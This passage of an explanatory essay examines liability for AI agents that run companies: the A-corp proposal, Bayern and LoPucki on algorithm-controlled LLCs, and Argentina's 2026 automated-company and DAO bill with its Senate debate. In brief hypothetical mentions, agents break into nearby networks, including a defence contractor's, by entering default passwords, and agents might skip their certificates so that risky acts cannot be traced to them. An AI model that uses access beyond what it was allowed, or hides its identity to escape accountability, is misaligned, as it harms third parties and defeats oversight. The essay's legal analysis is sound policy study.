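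Another difficulty is that, under the proposal, the A-corp has legally acted only when an agent uses the certificate. This makes sense for contracts, because a bank can refuse an unsigned request. It works badly for the home-network story, where the agents got into nearby networks by entering default passwords. An ordinary router accepts a correct password without requiring a certificate. Tokens might show that the household's A-corp had sent agents to look for networks, but perhaps not which agent entered the defence contractor's network.

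The rule could also give agents a reason not to use their certificates for risky work. The proposed penalties for acting without credentials would discourage this only if someone could identify the agent. A better rule for injuries would make an A-corp liable whenever a victim could prove, with the certificate or other evidence, that its agents were responsible.

### Bayern and LoPucki on companies run by algorithms

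The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing company law lets software control a company. Many American states let the members of a limited liability company (LLC) write its internal rules almost as they like. A founder could form an LLC as its only member, write rules that require it to do whatever a particular program decides, and then resign. The program would then control a company that could still own property and sign contracts. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern suggested ways around such rules, including two LLCs that own each other.

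An ownerless LLC would have an unusual advantage for people injured years later, since no owner could take out its money and close it. But nobody would have to add money or correct the program's mistakes, and a victim might find no human to sue.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control companies in this way, but thought it dangerous. LoPucki expected such companies to do best in crime, because the police would have no human to arrest. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so a company run by an algorithm could pass for an ordinary business. LoPucki therefore argued for a ban, but doubted that one government could enforce it, because a company can move its registration to a more permissive place.

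Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would have known human owners, and that governments could control what these companies need. An A-corp registered in a permissive country would still need American customers and computing power. This is a good answer for legitimate businesses but a weaker one for criminals, who could run an open-weight model on their own computers without registering anything. A ban would have the same weakness, so LoPucki's worry about secret control is a stronger argument for disclosing who owns a company than for forbidding agents to run one.

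### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's general company law, which dates from 1972. Article 14 would allow "automated companies" that AI agents could run entirely. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib discuss the proposal in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. An automated company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would be liable with its own assets for harm its agents caused.

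Argentina's bill would make human shareholders optional, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). An A-corp, by contrast, always has human owners.

Articles 258 to 265 of the bill would create a separate type of company for DAOs. Only people whose identity the DAO had checked could hold its tokens. Humans would have to serve as its administrators, and the public register would record their names. Its accounts would have to let someone reconstruct its finances at any later date, which could help a victim who comes forward late find out where the money went.

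A DAO would also need a human promoter to sign its founding documents. The Next Web notes that the promoter would have unlimited liability for the DAO's obligations at formation. But this liability to outsiders would end once the DAO completed its registration and took over those obligations, usually long before any latent harm appeared. After that, a victim could claim against the DAO's assets, or against an administrator who had deliberately done wrong, abused their powers or broken the law.

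A DAO would have to dissolve if its main program could never run again, or if it permanently lost access to the program through no fault of its members. A serious software failure could therefore cause harm and also force the company that should pay for that harm to dissolve.

### Harari, Suleyman and Milei's reply

The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing accountable humans from a company's decisions creates a liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari answered that this company burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Milei replied that a legal category for AI-run companies would make them easier to regulate, because officials would have a named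 organisation to deal with.

Suleyman's objection is weak against a company form. Nobody thinks a corporation has feelings, yet the law lets it own property and be sued because this is useful. Harari's objection is stronger, because a victim can recover almost nothing from a company with few assets and no responsible human.

Milei's reply works only if a victim can connect the harm to the named company. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post argues that Article 14 doesn't ensure this. Without a registry of keys and disclosed owners, the rule that a company answers for its agents may never be applied to the right company. The post calls the required word in the name "A label, not a leash". Its authors have their own proposal to promote, but the criticism is fair. Customers can see from the label that software runs the company, but it doesn't help a stranger find out whose agent altered a record.

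### What happened in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, defended it before a Senate committee on 24 June. He said he saw no reason to think the proposed companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Opposition senators wanted rules to make automated companies responsible and traceable, and the meeting ended without a committee report (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The debate then paused until 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

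On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also reports that the government decided to change these rules after weeks of objections. The change would matter most for the automated companies in Article 14, because the bill already required human administrators for DAOs. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) nonetheless describes the change as the end of fully automated DAOs.

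How much a responsible person would help victims depends on the bill's wording, which was still unsettled. Bullrich promised "physical" responsible persons, but also spoke of requiring at least one legal person with enough expertise to control automated systems, and a legal person can be a company. iProfesional says that either a human or a legal person could take responsibility. If so, an owner could appoint a second company with no money, leaving the victim with another defendant unable to pay. Requiring a human or an insured company would avoid this.

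iProfesional did not expect a vote by the full Senate before the second week of September. Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14*, in which a provincial senate asks the province's national senators to protect its powers, treats the bill as still under consideration. There was no sign of a vote by early December 2026. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies but provides for human responsibility and the identification of their real owners. On ownership, it is closer to the A-corp proposal than the government's original text was.

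### The clinic example

Suppose the company that moved the clinic's records had been an A-corp, and its subagents had used tokens to enter the new system. Three years later, the patient could trace the error to the company and find its owner in the registry. The subagent's mistake would count as the company's own act, so the patient wouldn't have to identify the subagent. A narrow token would probably not have prevented the mistake, because the subagent needed permission to write the records and left a field out.

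The patient would still face a closed company and an owner who had received $50,000. Limited liability would leave at least $1.95 million of the loss unpaid, unless the registry had required insurance that covered late claims or the owner had been personally careless.

Article 14 of Argentina's original bill would have put the word "Automatizada" in the company's name, so the clinic would have known that software ran the company, but the patient might never have seen the name. The August change could let the patient sue a responsible person as well as the company. The patient could recover the whole loss if that person were a hospital software firm with $2 million of insurance that still covered the claim, and if the final law made the firm liable for the company's mistakes. If the responsible person were another company with no assets, the patient would recover nothing more.
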